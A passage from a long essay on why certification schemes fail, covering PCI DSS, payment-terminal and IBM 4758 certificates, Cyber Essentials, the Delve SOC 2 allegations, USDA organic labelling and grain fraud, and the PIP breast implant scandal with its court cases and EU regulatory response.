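All four compliance experts who reviewed the findings had seen auditors use such documents as line-by-line checklists, which supports reading the standard this literally, even though its writers presumably expected some common sense. The expert on PCI DSS, who came from an organisation on the council, reviewed 20 of the 46 problems, confirmed 18 from experience and called the other two plausible. This is one person's judgement, and neither the expert nor the researchers measured how many breaches the problems had caused.

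The study led to some repairs. The council's working group told the researchers that its draft of version 4 already extended the rules beyond the card-data segment, and that it was considering their comments on ambiguous wording. But the published version still lets companies take systems out of scope by isolating them from card data. Many organisations don't wait for the standard to improve. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examines how providers of essential services add their own security measures to fill the gaps.

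### The paperclip and the vault

Certificates for payment equipment have failed in similar ways. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) describe the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their PINs. Its sellers advertised that it had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international security standard. The criteria required the terminal to resist bugging devices, but a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back of the terminal had room for the bug.

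When the researchers asked who had evaluated the terminal, nobody would tell them or show them the report. They eventually learned that a licensed laboratory had done some kind of evaluation. Common Criteria also requires a government body to review the work and issue a certificate, and none had done so. The British banking association that ran the scheme called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction that few shopkeepers probably understood.

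The IBM 4758, a small armoured computer in which banks kept their encryption keys, had earned the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American government standard. Wire mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it against physical tampering. However, the evaluators had not examined the IBM software that controlled which keys the device would release and to whom.

The most sensitive keys were 112 bits long, and the software would export one only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key, which is far too long to guess. A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, though, and for compatibility with older systems the device also handled single 56-bit keys, which a computer can find by trying every possibility. This allowed a dishonest employee to proceed as follows:

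1. Have the device generate two 56-bit keys.
2. Work out both by trial and error, which takes at most 2 × 2^56 guesses instead of the 2^112 possibilities for a proper long key.
3. Join them into one 112-bit key, which the software accepted because it did not check that the two halves belonged together.
4. Have the device export the bank's keys encrypted under this new key, then decrypt them.

The guessing took two days in 2001. The certificate was accurate about the armour, and the attack didn't touch the armour.

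Murdoch and colleagues trace Common Criteria and FIPS 140 back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense by a committee that Willis Ware chaired. Ware wanted experts to certify a system's design and then each installation, including the people and procedures around it. He also warned against connecting certified components to uncertified ones. The two standards kept only the design stage. They also let manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory that evaluated their products, whereas under an earlier standard, the "Orange Book", the US National Security Agency did the evaluations itself. Laboratories that kept their standards high complained of losing business, and in 2012 the researchers knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence.

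Evaluation by the government did not guarantee a meaningful result either. At a US National Academies workshop, a panellist recalled systems that had earned the Orange Book's C2 rating and said "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

These misunderstandings have hurt bank customers. When a customer disputes a withdrawal, the bank may cite its certified equipment as evidence that the customer was careless or is lying. Murdoch and colleagues, who have worked on such cases, say that banks often refuse to disclose the certification reports, so the customer's experts can't check what the evaluators left out.

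### Cyber Essentials

There is also evidence in favour of security certificates. Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access control and malware protection. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without.

Organisations with the certificate made 8 claims for every 100 made by a similar number of other organisations. If claims are rare and few companies hold the certificate, the likelihood ratio for avoiding a claim is about 12.5.

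Selection could easily explain part of the gap, because careful companies may be more likely to apply for the certificate and less likely to suffer an attack even without it. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every certified company was careful and every other company careless, the careless ones would have to make claims 12.5 times as often as the careful ones.

A company deciding whether to spend money on Cyber Essentials needs to know whether the controls prevent attacks. A buyer choosing between two suppliers only needs to know which is safer, and a certificate that attracts careful companies helps with that even if the controls do nothing. TRUSTe's seal instead attracted less trustworthy companies.

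A second objection to both is that insurance claims are a proxy for attacks, and small British companies can get free insurance with their certificate. A company that got its policy free, and has perhaps forgotten about it, may be slower to claim than one that bought cover. An experiment that randomly chose which companies to offer certification, and counted attacks on all of them, would settle most of these objections.

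### Delve

Somebody examined something in all these cases, but in March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of arranging security reports with hardly any examination behind them. Delve sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days, and had raised $32 million in July 2025. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, wrote as a client of the company and drew on the experience of people at other clients. The article alleged that Delve supplied fake evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them without checking. AICPA rules require the auditor to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently.

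In December 2025, an anonymous emailer told Delve's clients that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports open to the public. DeepDelver obtained 494 SOC 2 reports from it and found that 493 contained the same clumsy sentence about scanning devices for malware.

This finding is narrower than the claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The sentence appeared in the section where a company describes its own security. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. If hundreds of companies adopt the same stock policies, their descriptions will naturally share sentences.

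Templates don't explain the auditors' findings as easily. In all 259 leaked Type II reports, the auditor reported being unable to test the same controls because the company had not suffered a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff. DeepDelver concedes that the lack of incidents might be real. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident during the audit period, there would be about a 7% chance that all 259 avoided one. The lack of staff changes is much harder to believe. With a 5% chance per company, the probability that none of the 259 had one is 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000.

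DeepDelver also found drafts in which the auditor's verdict was complete but the client's name, description and signature were still blank. An auditor could have replaced the stock conclusions before signing, and a comparison with the signed versions would show whether anyone did. DeepDelver's account of the final stage is damning, if true. Some employees at the writer's company had missed their training and device checks, but Delve marked everything as complete and the company passed.

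The writer is anonymous, has a grievance, and admits to adopting policies the company knew were inaccurate and keeping quiet about it to win business. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had already told clients that the December email contained false claims and that their reports were valid.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had since removed the company from its directory. Several prominent clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to rivals. In April, Delve dropped audit firms that it considered substandard and offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news site. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but admitting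 poor work does not prove the charge of fabrication.

The charge is false attestation, meaning that the statements in the reports were untrue. The IBM 4758 failed differently, because its certificate was true but verified the wrong property. Adding controls to SOC 2 would not prevent false attestation, because someone willing to invent board minutes can also invent evidence for the new controls. The remedy is to check the auditors, or for buyers to ask to see the evidence themselves.

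Many buyers evidently did neither. DeepDelver recounts that quite a few large customers ticked a box without looking at the company's report. A supplier with such buyers gains nothing from a careful audit and may as well pick the quickest and cheapest. During negotiations, Delve cut its price for the writer's company from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test. Confidentiality also made stock wording hard to detect. Each buyer who did read a report saw only that one, and could not see that a normal-looking sentence was one of 493 copies.

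Other, stricter buyers caught the problem without a leak. They asked the writer's company for its penetration-test report, which did not exist because Delve had told the company that an automated scan would be enough. The company lost several deals as a result. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification, as this one did, may also be legally liable for it.

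## Organic food labels

A food shopper has only the label to go on, whereas a corporate buyer who doubts a SOC 2 report can ask the supplier for the evidence behind it. The best-known such label in the United States is the Department of Agriculture's "USDA Organic" seal. Organic food often costs twice as much as conventional food, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford study shows little evidence of health benefits from organic foods*. The seal certifies how farmers and food companies produced the food, but many buyers also take it to mean that the food is safer, more nutritious or free of pesticides.

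### What the certifier checks

Congress ordered a national organic standard in 1990 to replace dozens of competing state and private ones. USDA writes the standard and accredits the certifiers, which are mostly private companies and state agencies. The standard bars organic farmers from using genetically engineered crops, sewage sludge, and most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, and it requires them to give their animals organic feed.

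The procedure, set out in eCFR's *General requirements for certification*, the online edition of the federal regulations, runs as follows:

1. The farmer writes a plan of how the farm will operate and sends it to a certifier with a fee.
2. The certifier reads the plan and judges whether the farm could comply.
3. An inspector visits, compares the plan with what the farmer actually does, and checks that the quantities bought and grown account for the quantities sold.
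4. The certifier reviews the inspector's report and issues the certificate.

Every year after that, the farmer updates the plan, pays again and has an inspection. The farmer also keeps records for five years. Certifiers have to make unannounced visits to only 5% of the farms and companies they certify each year.

Organic certification relies little on laboratory tests. eCFR's *Inspection and Testing, Reporting, and Exclusion from Sale* requires a certifier to take samples from at least 5% of its farms and companies each year. If it tested exactly that share and chose at random, a farm would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of going ten years without a test. A positive result doesn't necessarily disqualify the food. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a legal maximum, called a tolerance, for each pesticide on each crop, and organic food may contain up to 5% of it. If the tolerance is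 10 parts per million, a farmer can still sell a crop with 0.4 parts per million as organic.

Organic farmers are also allowed to spray some pesticides, including certain plant extracts and products based on copper or sulphur. A shopper who takes the seal to mean "no pesticides" is therefore wrong even when everyone has followed the rules.

### The disclaimer USDA refused

*USDA's Proposed Organic Rule*, a White House memo by Kagan and Katzen (1998), recounts a dispute in which the government foresaw this misunderstanding. The president's budget office argued to USDA that consumers would probably read "organic" as "safe", although there was no evidence that organic food was any safer. It might even carry more dangerous microbes, because organic farmers use manure. The budget office and the White House's economic staff suggested adding words to the effect that organic food "may be no more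 or less safe" than other food. USDA objected strongly, replying that the label described only production methods and that the department would not advertise it as having anything to do with safety.

The National Food Processors Association later asked for a similar disclaimer. USDA refused again when it released the final standard in December 2000 (CBS News, *First National Organic Standards Released*, 2000), but changed the seal to look less like the shield on government-inspected meat. It also removed the word "certified" from the seal (Packaging World, *Organic labeling finalized*).

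*Alternative Organic* (2018), a food-law paper, quotes Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman as saying that the organic label was "a marketing tool" and "not a statement about food safety". He added that it was not a judgement about nutrition or quality. The Cato Institute's *USDA's Meaningless Organic Label* contrasts this with his promise in the same speech that buyers would know exactly what they were buying. The two statements are compatible if shoppers are buying a method of farming, but few of them will have heard the speech.

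### What shoppers infer

Surveys from around that time found that people bought organic food for several reasons, including personal safety, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Psychologists have since run experiments on the "halo effect", in which one attractive feature improves people's opinion of a thing's other features. *The Organic Halo Effect* (Besson, Durand and Zerhouni, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which people judged organic foods to be lower in calories and fat, and suitable for eating more often. People were also more forgiving of someone who skipped exercise after choosing organic food.

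Their own experiment produced a weaker and stranger result. They showed 198 adults in France pictures of 20 dishes, half high in calories, such as four-cheese pizza, and half low, such as tomato soup. One group saw all the dishes labelled organic, and the other saw them all labelled conventional. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each dish had fewer or more calories than other brands' versions.

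Overall, the label made no significant difference. The organic group's ratings were about a quarter of a point lower for the high-calorie dishes and slightly higher for the low-calorie ones. Participants also thought people could eat the conventional dishes more often, the reverse of the earlier finding. The halo seems to exist for some foods, but it is small and its direction isn't consistent.

Giving people more information may not fix the problem. Every picture came with the dish's actual calorie, protein, carbohydrate and fat content, yet the organic label most swayed the participants who said they often read such information. An earlier experiment had found the opposite.

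### Residues and nutrition

Buyers who expect organic food to have fewer pesticide residues are mostly right. *Higher antioxidant and lower cadmium concentrations and lower incidence of pesticide residues* (Barański, Średnicka-Tober and colleagues, 2014) pooled the available comparisons and found detectable residues in 11% of organic samples and 46% of conventional ones. The odds that a sample had no detectable residue were about 8 to 1 for organic crops and 1.2 to 1 for conventional crops. If organic crops are a small share of the total, the seal multiplies the odds that a crop has no detectable residue by nearly 7 (its likelihood ratio), even though the certifier seldom tests for residues. The estimate is based on only eleven studies, eight of them about a single crop, and none covered cereals.

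Crystal Smith-Spangler, Dena Bravata and colleagues at Stanford reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review, from 2012. Stanford's announcement described organic produce as 30% less likely to be contaminated. This is almost certainly a difference of 30 percentage points, close to the 35 that Barański and colleagues found, because the two reviews used nearly the same residue studies. A 30% relative reduction would be a much smaller effect.

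Genetic Literacy Project's *Fraud or drift?* (2015), an article on an advocacy site, reports that USDA tests found prohibited substances in 43% of organic food. Many of these could be legal traces, since pesticides can drift from a neighbour's field or persist in soil for years. A count of detections therefore doesn't show how many farmers cheated. More sensitive equipment or a different mix of crops might explain why the figure is so much higher than 11%. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it without a matching figure for conventional food from the same laboratories.

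Lower pesticide residues don't necessarily improve health. The Stanford team found that residues in both organic and conventional food were generally within legal limits. Barański and colleagues respond that scientists still dispute the safety of some permitted pesticides and that regulators don't require tests of mixtures. But they concede that nobody can estimate the health benefit of avoiding pesticides.

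The reviews reached opposite main conclusions about nutrition. *Next Course in Organic Debate* (Holzman, 2009) describes a review for Britain's Food Standards Agency that used 55 studies and found organic crops no more nutritious than conventional ones. The Stanford team examined 237 studies and found no strong evidence of a nutritional advantage. Barański and colleagues used 343 studies and found that organic crops had higher concentrations of many antioxidants, with average differences of 19% to 69% for the main groups, and less of the toxic metal cadmium.

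Barański and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to statistical power, since a small average difference is easier to detect with more studies. They also included experiments in which researchers grew crops organically on their own plots, which the British review had left out because the plots weren't certified. These experiments are good evidence of how organic methods affect a crop, but weaker evidence of what a shopper gets by buying certified food. However, Barański and colleagues found similar results in farm and shop samples for most substances.

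The two reviews' findings were also closer to each other than the headlines were. The American College of Physicians' *No Nutritional or Safety Differences Between Organic and Conventional Foods* (2012) mentions that the Stanford review also found more phenols, a group of compounds that includes many antioxidants, in organic produce. The review considered this evidence weak. Barański and colleagues found signs of publication bias for about half of the substances they examined, which suggests that some studies with dull results were never published. Organic crops also had less protein and fibre.

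There is little evidence that higher antioxidant levels in organic produce make people healthier. The human studies in the Stanford review lasted from two days to two years. Vigar, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Organic Versus Conventional Food Consumption*, found 35 papers on health outcomes, but few were clinical trials that measured direct improvements. A later review, *Potential Health Benefits of a Diet Rich in Organic Fruit and Vegetables*, found 12 human studies, six of which reported a significant association with health, and drew no firm conclusion.

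### Randy Constant's grain

A shopper who cares only about farming methods has another problem, because the methods may leave no trace in the food. A herbicide sprayed in May can break down before harvest, and a plant takes up much the same nitrogen from synthetic fertiliser as from manure. *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa, describes a farmer named Mark Haines who sold grain as organic after planting treated seed, which the rules prohibit. A buyer could hardly have seen from the harvested grain that the seed had been treated.

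Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer with a grain brokerage in Iowa, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019). The sales totaled at least $142 million. His 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States that year.

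Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and told customers that the grain came from them. Some of it came from other growers' conventional fields, some was a mixture of organic and conventional grain, and some grew on the certified fields after they had been sprayed with banned chemicals. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied Constant admitted they knew what was happening.

Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle. An inspector visiting a farm that bought it would have found invoices for organic feed from a certified supplier, so an honest farmer could pass a careful inspection and still sell meat that was not organic. The judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison. According to the News Tribune's *Leader of largest US organic food fraud gets 10 years*, the judge said customers had paid extra for food they believed was better for the environment and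 their own health.

In a *New Yorker* article about the case, Ian Parker wrote that a ton of organic soybeans differed from a ton of conventional ones only in "the story you can tell about them". The Organic Trade Association's *Just the Facts, Please* replies that no single test exists because organic certification covers a process, including soil quality, biodiversity and animal welfare, which a chemist can't measure in a soybean. This is fair, but it means buyers depend on the inspectors. The association concedes that checking sales against acreage was a "soft spot". If a farm has 1,000 acres that yield 100 bushels each, an inspector should ask questions when it sells 300,000 bushels.

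### The 2024 enforcement rule

USDA responded with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, published in January 2023 and fully in effect from 19 March 2024. According to the Federal Register (2023), certifiers must now use every annual inspection to check that quantities add up and to trace products back to the previous certified business. Every shipment of organic imports needs an electronic certificate. Importers had to be certified from July 2025, according to GHY's *USDA Finalizes July 15 Enforcement Date for Organic Importer Certification Requirement* (2025).

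These checks would have made it much harder for Constant to pass off other growers' grain. They would have done less to expose the spraying, because the acreage, harvest and sales for the sprayed fields would all have matched.

The early results are encouraging but don't show whether fraud has fallen. Jennifer Tucker, who runs USDA's National Organic Program, said that up to 95% of import certificates were valid, according to the Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025), but that figure only covers paperwork. The National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* (2026) describes two investigations that began with irregularities in the import data. One importer of plant extracts and juices from China could not show that the products were organic, and the case led to a supplier's suspension. Another had imported frozen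 vegetables without the required certificates and had to send the non-compliant ones back.

In a third case, a laboratory test found a prohibited substance in raspberries from Mexico, and California's organic programme complained to USDA. The grower had used the same sprayer on conventional onions and organic fields without cleaning it properly, which sales records would not show.

Residue tests can miss substances that a farmer applied. In comments to the USDA in 2024 and 2025, many people asked for a clear rule that food is not organic if the farmer deliberately used a banned substance, whether or not a laboratory can detect it.

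### Who is at fault

The best defence of the seal is that many buyers want what it certifies. When USDA's first draft, in 1997, left open the use of irradiation, genetic engineering and sewage sludge, the department received almost 200,000 comments, most hostile. Glickman thought all three were safe but dropped them because they didn't fit what people meant by organic. The comments are imperfect evidence of what ordinary shoppers want. According to a *Los Angeles Times* article filed with Kagan and Katzen's memo, the first 100,000 or so included about 70,000 form letters, many from readers of a gardening magazine and customers of a politically active telephone company. Still, Bravata, whose review found little health benefit, listed animal welfare and the environment among good reasons to buy organic.

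These buyers can be disappointed too. Morath (2024) argues in *Regulating Organic* that many sellers follow the federal rules while neglecting the soil, animals and communities that the organic movement cared about. Morath calls it "quasi-greenwashing" when a business obeys a standard but takes advantage of customers' confusion about it. Someone who pictures hens on a small farm may be buying from a large company that meets every requirement. In that case the standard requires less than its reputation suggests, and USDA could tighten it.

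Constant's fraud was a failure of inspection, which the 2024 rule partly addresses. Shoppers who believe organic food is more nutritious or safer are mainly drawing their own inference, since USDA never certified either. But sellers profit from that inference, and USDA chose a seal that allows it after its own colleagues had warned about the danger. A disclaimer might not have helped much, if people can misjudge a pizza even with its calorie count in front of them.

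USDA was also reluctant to find out what buyers believed. In 1998 White House staff proposed a survey of whether people bought organic food because of unproven safety claims. According to an aide's email, Glickman strongly opposed mentioning the survey in the rule's preamble, because doing so would bring safety into the rule, and he also opposed any accompanying consumer education.

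## The PIP breast implants and their European safety mark

Organic inspectors in the United States have to check that what a farm bought and grew accounts for what it sold. European auditors of medical devices had no such duty in the 2000s, when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, which medical devices need before they can be sold in the European Union. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the implants' design and PIP's quality procedures.

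### How an implant got the mark

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own product to declare that it meets EU requirements. For the riskiest medical devices, known as Class III, the manufacturer first needs approval from a notified body. This is a certifier, usually a private firm, that a national government has judged competent and reported ("notified") to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The EU's AI Act later adopted the same arrangement for some AI systems.

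A 1993 directive contained the rules that applied to PIP. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* describes the procedure:

1. The manufacturer writes down the policies and procedures by which it designs, makes and inspects its devices. These are its quality system.
2. The notified body audits the quality system and visits the factory. It must presume that a system which follows the relevant European standards is good enough.
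3. The manufacturer submits a dossier on the product's design, manufacture and performance. The notified body examines the dossier, asks for more tests if it wants them, and certifies the design.
4. The manufacturer declares that its products conform and applies the mark.
5. The notified body returns from time to time to make sure that the manufacturer is following the approved system. It "may" also arrive unannounced and test products.

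No step required anyone outside the company to open a finished implant and check its contents. This is a reasonable way to supervise a manufacturer that wants to make good implants, since opening an implant destroys it and sound procedures prevent mistakes in the ones left unopened. But the method is weak against a manufacturer that lies, because the auditors work largely from documents the manufacturer has written.

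### Seven years of the wrong gel

TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval on 17 October 2002, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. Criminal investigators later found that PIP began using the unapproved gel the same month as the renewal. The EU moved breast implants into Class III in 2003, so PIP had to send TÜV a design dossier, which named a silicone gel from the American company Nusil. TÜV certified the design on 15 March 2004, 19 days after PIP submitted it. The certificate may have been a fair assessment of the design, but by then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year.

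PIP used industrial gel to save money. The gel cost about a seventh as much as medical gel, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

The French medicines agency, now called ANSM, found the fraud after it noticed a rise in implant ruptures in late 2009, according to its *Implants mammaires PIP pré-remplis de gel de silicone*. Its inspectors went to PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the dossier. The agency suspended sales and use of the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. In 2013 a court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

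PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. Estimates of the number of women who received them range from about 300,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021) to as many as 400,000 (Louis, *PIP breast implant scandal enters next phase*, 2018). About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of those had an implant removed. The French health ministry had recommended removal as a precaution because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. DW also reports a British finding that PIP's implants ruptured about twice as often as others.

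### What the auditors could have seen

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the facts that Germany's highest civil court sent to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV announced every visit, never inspected PIP's business records and never ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. TÜV agrees that it "never tested the implants", and adds in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that EU law required it to certify the quality system instead.

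Announcing audits in advance helped PIP. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard an audit was coming. They also removed purchases of that gel from the company's computer records but left the entries for Nusil gel.

PIP's purchase records should have revealed the fraud. The Cour de cassation recounts that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants meant to contain the gel, as many as in the previous three years together. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP needed about six tonnes of gel that it had no record of buying.

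TÜV argued that nobody would do this calculation unless they already suspected something. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from a long list of raw materials, work out how many implants needed it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That difficulty might excuse missing a dip in purchases, but it is a poor excuse for missing a year with none. The auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

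TÜV had a better point about the ruptures. Citing a report by the French authorities, it said that the cumulative rupture rate for PIP's gel implants stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. Implants can take years to fail, and some patients won't notice or report a rupture. So ruptures, the outcome patients cared about, gave a warning only after PIP had been selling the implants for seven years.

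There had been other signs of trouble. American regulators refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, and France suspended them from December 2000 until April 2001. TÜV answered that nobody had told it about the American decision and that none of these events suggested a problem with the gel. The Cour de cassation didn't need to settle this because it considered the purchase records sufficient.

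### What surgeons took the mark to mean

In DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013), Mario Ceravolo, deputy head of an association of Italian aesthetic doctors, said "We were tricked by a product that carried the CE label" and added that the implants had, at first sight, all the physical characteristics the operation called for. One statement from a professional body is thin evidence that surgeons relied on the mark, and they had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But they very likely did rely on it, since a surgeon has no means of analysing the gel in a sealed implant.

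The mark could not help a surgeon choose between brands. Every implant legally on sale had to carry it, so among those implants, bad ones were as likely to have it as good ones. The mark was useful only if the procedure for granting it kept bad implants off the market.

PIP's declaration that its implants met the requirements was false. TÜV's design certificate was true, but it covered only the design in the dossier, not the implants leaving the factory. TÜV's approval of the quality system is harder to defend, because TÜV's periodic audits were supposed to confirm that PIP was following the approved procedures, and PIP wasn't.

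### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices.

Two German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP, not Schmitt, and that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. It also found that regular, announced visits were enough when there was no reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a notified body had to inspect devices, read business records or make unannounced visits.

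The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. The directive only said that a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits. But a notified body also had to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and the court reasoned that this duty would be "a dead letter" if the body could ignore evidence of a problem. Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary".

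The court also corrected the German judges, ruling that the purpose of the audits was to protect patients. Whether an injured patient could claim money from a careless notified body was a matter for national law, because the directive did not mention such claims. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court thought this was not enough to give patients a right to compensation.

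The ruling gives certifiers an awkward incentive not to look for evidence, because they must act on it but have no general duty to inspect the records where they would find it.

That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). By TÜV Rheinland's count, German courts have rejected such claims in more than 240 decisions, and the last German claim failed for good in 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

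### The French courts disagree

In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €53 million to six distributors and about 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed the ruling in July 2015, finding that TÜV had fulfilled its obligations as a certifier, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015).

The Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the court applied the Schmitt ruling to reach the opposite result. Because TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records, it should have investigated further, and might then have found that the amount of Nusil gel bore no relation to the number of implants sold.

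The German and French courts relied on different facts. The German courts understood that TÜV had never inspected business records, so it had seen no evidence that would trigger its duty to act. The French courts had statements in which the auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. TÜV lost in France partly because its auditors said they had made this check. If the law went no further, auditors could reduce their legal risk by checking less, but a court could also find it negligent to skip such a basic step.

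A second group of claims produced a larger judgment. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable to 13,456 women, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected the claims of another 6,205 whose papers did not prove that they had received the certified model. DW reports a figure of €3,000 per woman, which comes to about €40 million. Two years later, the same court set individual damages for 13 women at €7,000 to more than €37,000, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

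On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault against TÜV and its French subsidiary final, but annulled the rest of the 2021 judgment because the appeal judges had contradicted themselves. They had blamed TÜV for every implant that PIP marked from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have exposed it took place in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the parties can challenge that court's decision again. Women who received their implants before November 2004 presumably have a harder claim, since even a careful auditor might not have caught PIP by then.

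The Cour de cassation kept to its position in two 2024 rulings, holding that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). TÜV still maintains that its job was to verify procedures and that it was a victim of PIP. The French criminal courts did find that it was a victim, but a company can be the victim of a fraud and also negligent in failing to notice it.

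### Unannounced audits and the 2017 Regulation

The European Commission had already tried to close the gap without new legislation. It issued a recommendation on audits, which Lexaris reproduces, because notified bodies were interpreting the directive differently. The recommendation set benchmarks for unannounced audits but was not binding, and the Schmitt ruling then cast doubt on whether such audits were necessary, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

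The EU settled the question that spring with the Medical Device Regulation. *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux* (Wery, 2017) presented it as a response to the implant scandal that also aimed to update the rules for new technology. Its Annex IX turns the old "may" into a duty. A notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and arrive unannounced at least once every five years. During that visit it must test a sample from the production line or the finished stock, though it can take devices from the market instead. For Class III devices, the yearly audits must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made.

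That last check is the calculation that would have exposed PIP in 2004. Unannounced visits alone could have taken much longer. PIP's fraud lasted nearly seven and a half years, so at least one visit would have fallen within it, but a manufacturer that starts cheating the day after a visit could have almost five years before the next. A manufacturer that expects the quantity check can also forge invoices for the approved gel, which PIP had not done. To catch such a forgery, the auditor would need to test the implants or ask the supplier.

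The Regulation has delayed certification. Notified bodies had to qualify again under stricter criteria, and governments had approved only about 20 when the Regulation began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, according to the Commission. Hospitals risked losing devices whose old certificates were about to expire, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Some implants can therefore stay on the market with certificates issued under the old directive.

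The amount of fraud the new audits have prevented is much harder to measure, because a manufacturer that decides not to cheat leaves nothing to count. Outsiders also struggle to judge the notified bodies' work. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reported in 2023 that patients, victims and court experts wanted judges to order the release of clinical data held by manufacturers and notified bodies.

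## Emissions tests for diesel cars and audits of factory pollution

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard that auditors were coming. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on until it ended. Regulators and buyers want to know what a car emits on the road, but for decades the authorities approved cars based on their emissions in a laboratory. The problem was different in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors were supposed to measure what factories actually released, but many reported false figures.

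### The drive cycle

In a laboratory emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a drive cycle, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American cycle is FTP-75. Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasts just under 20 minutes and covers about 11 kilometres. Because every car follows the same schedule, laboratories can repeat the test and buyers can compare models.

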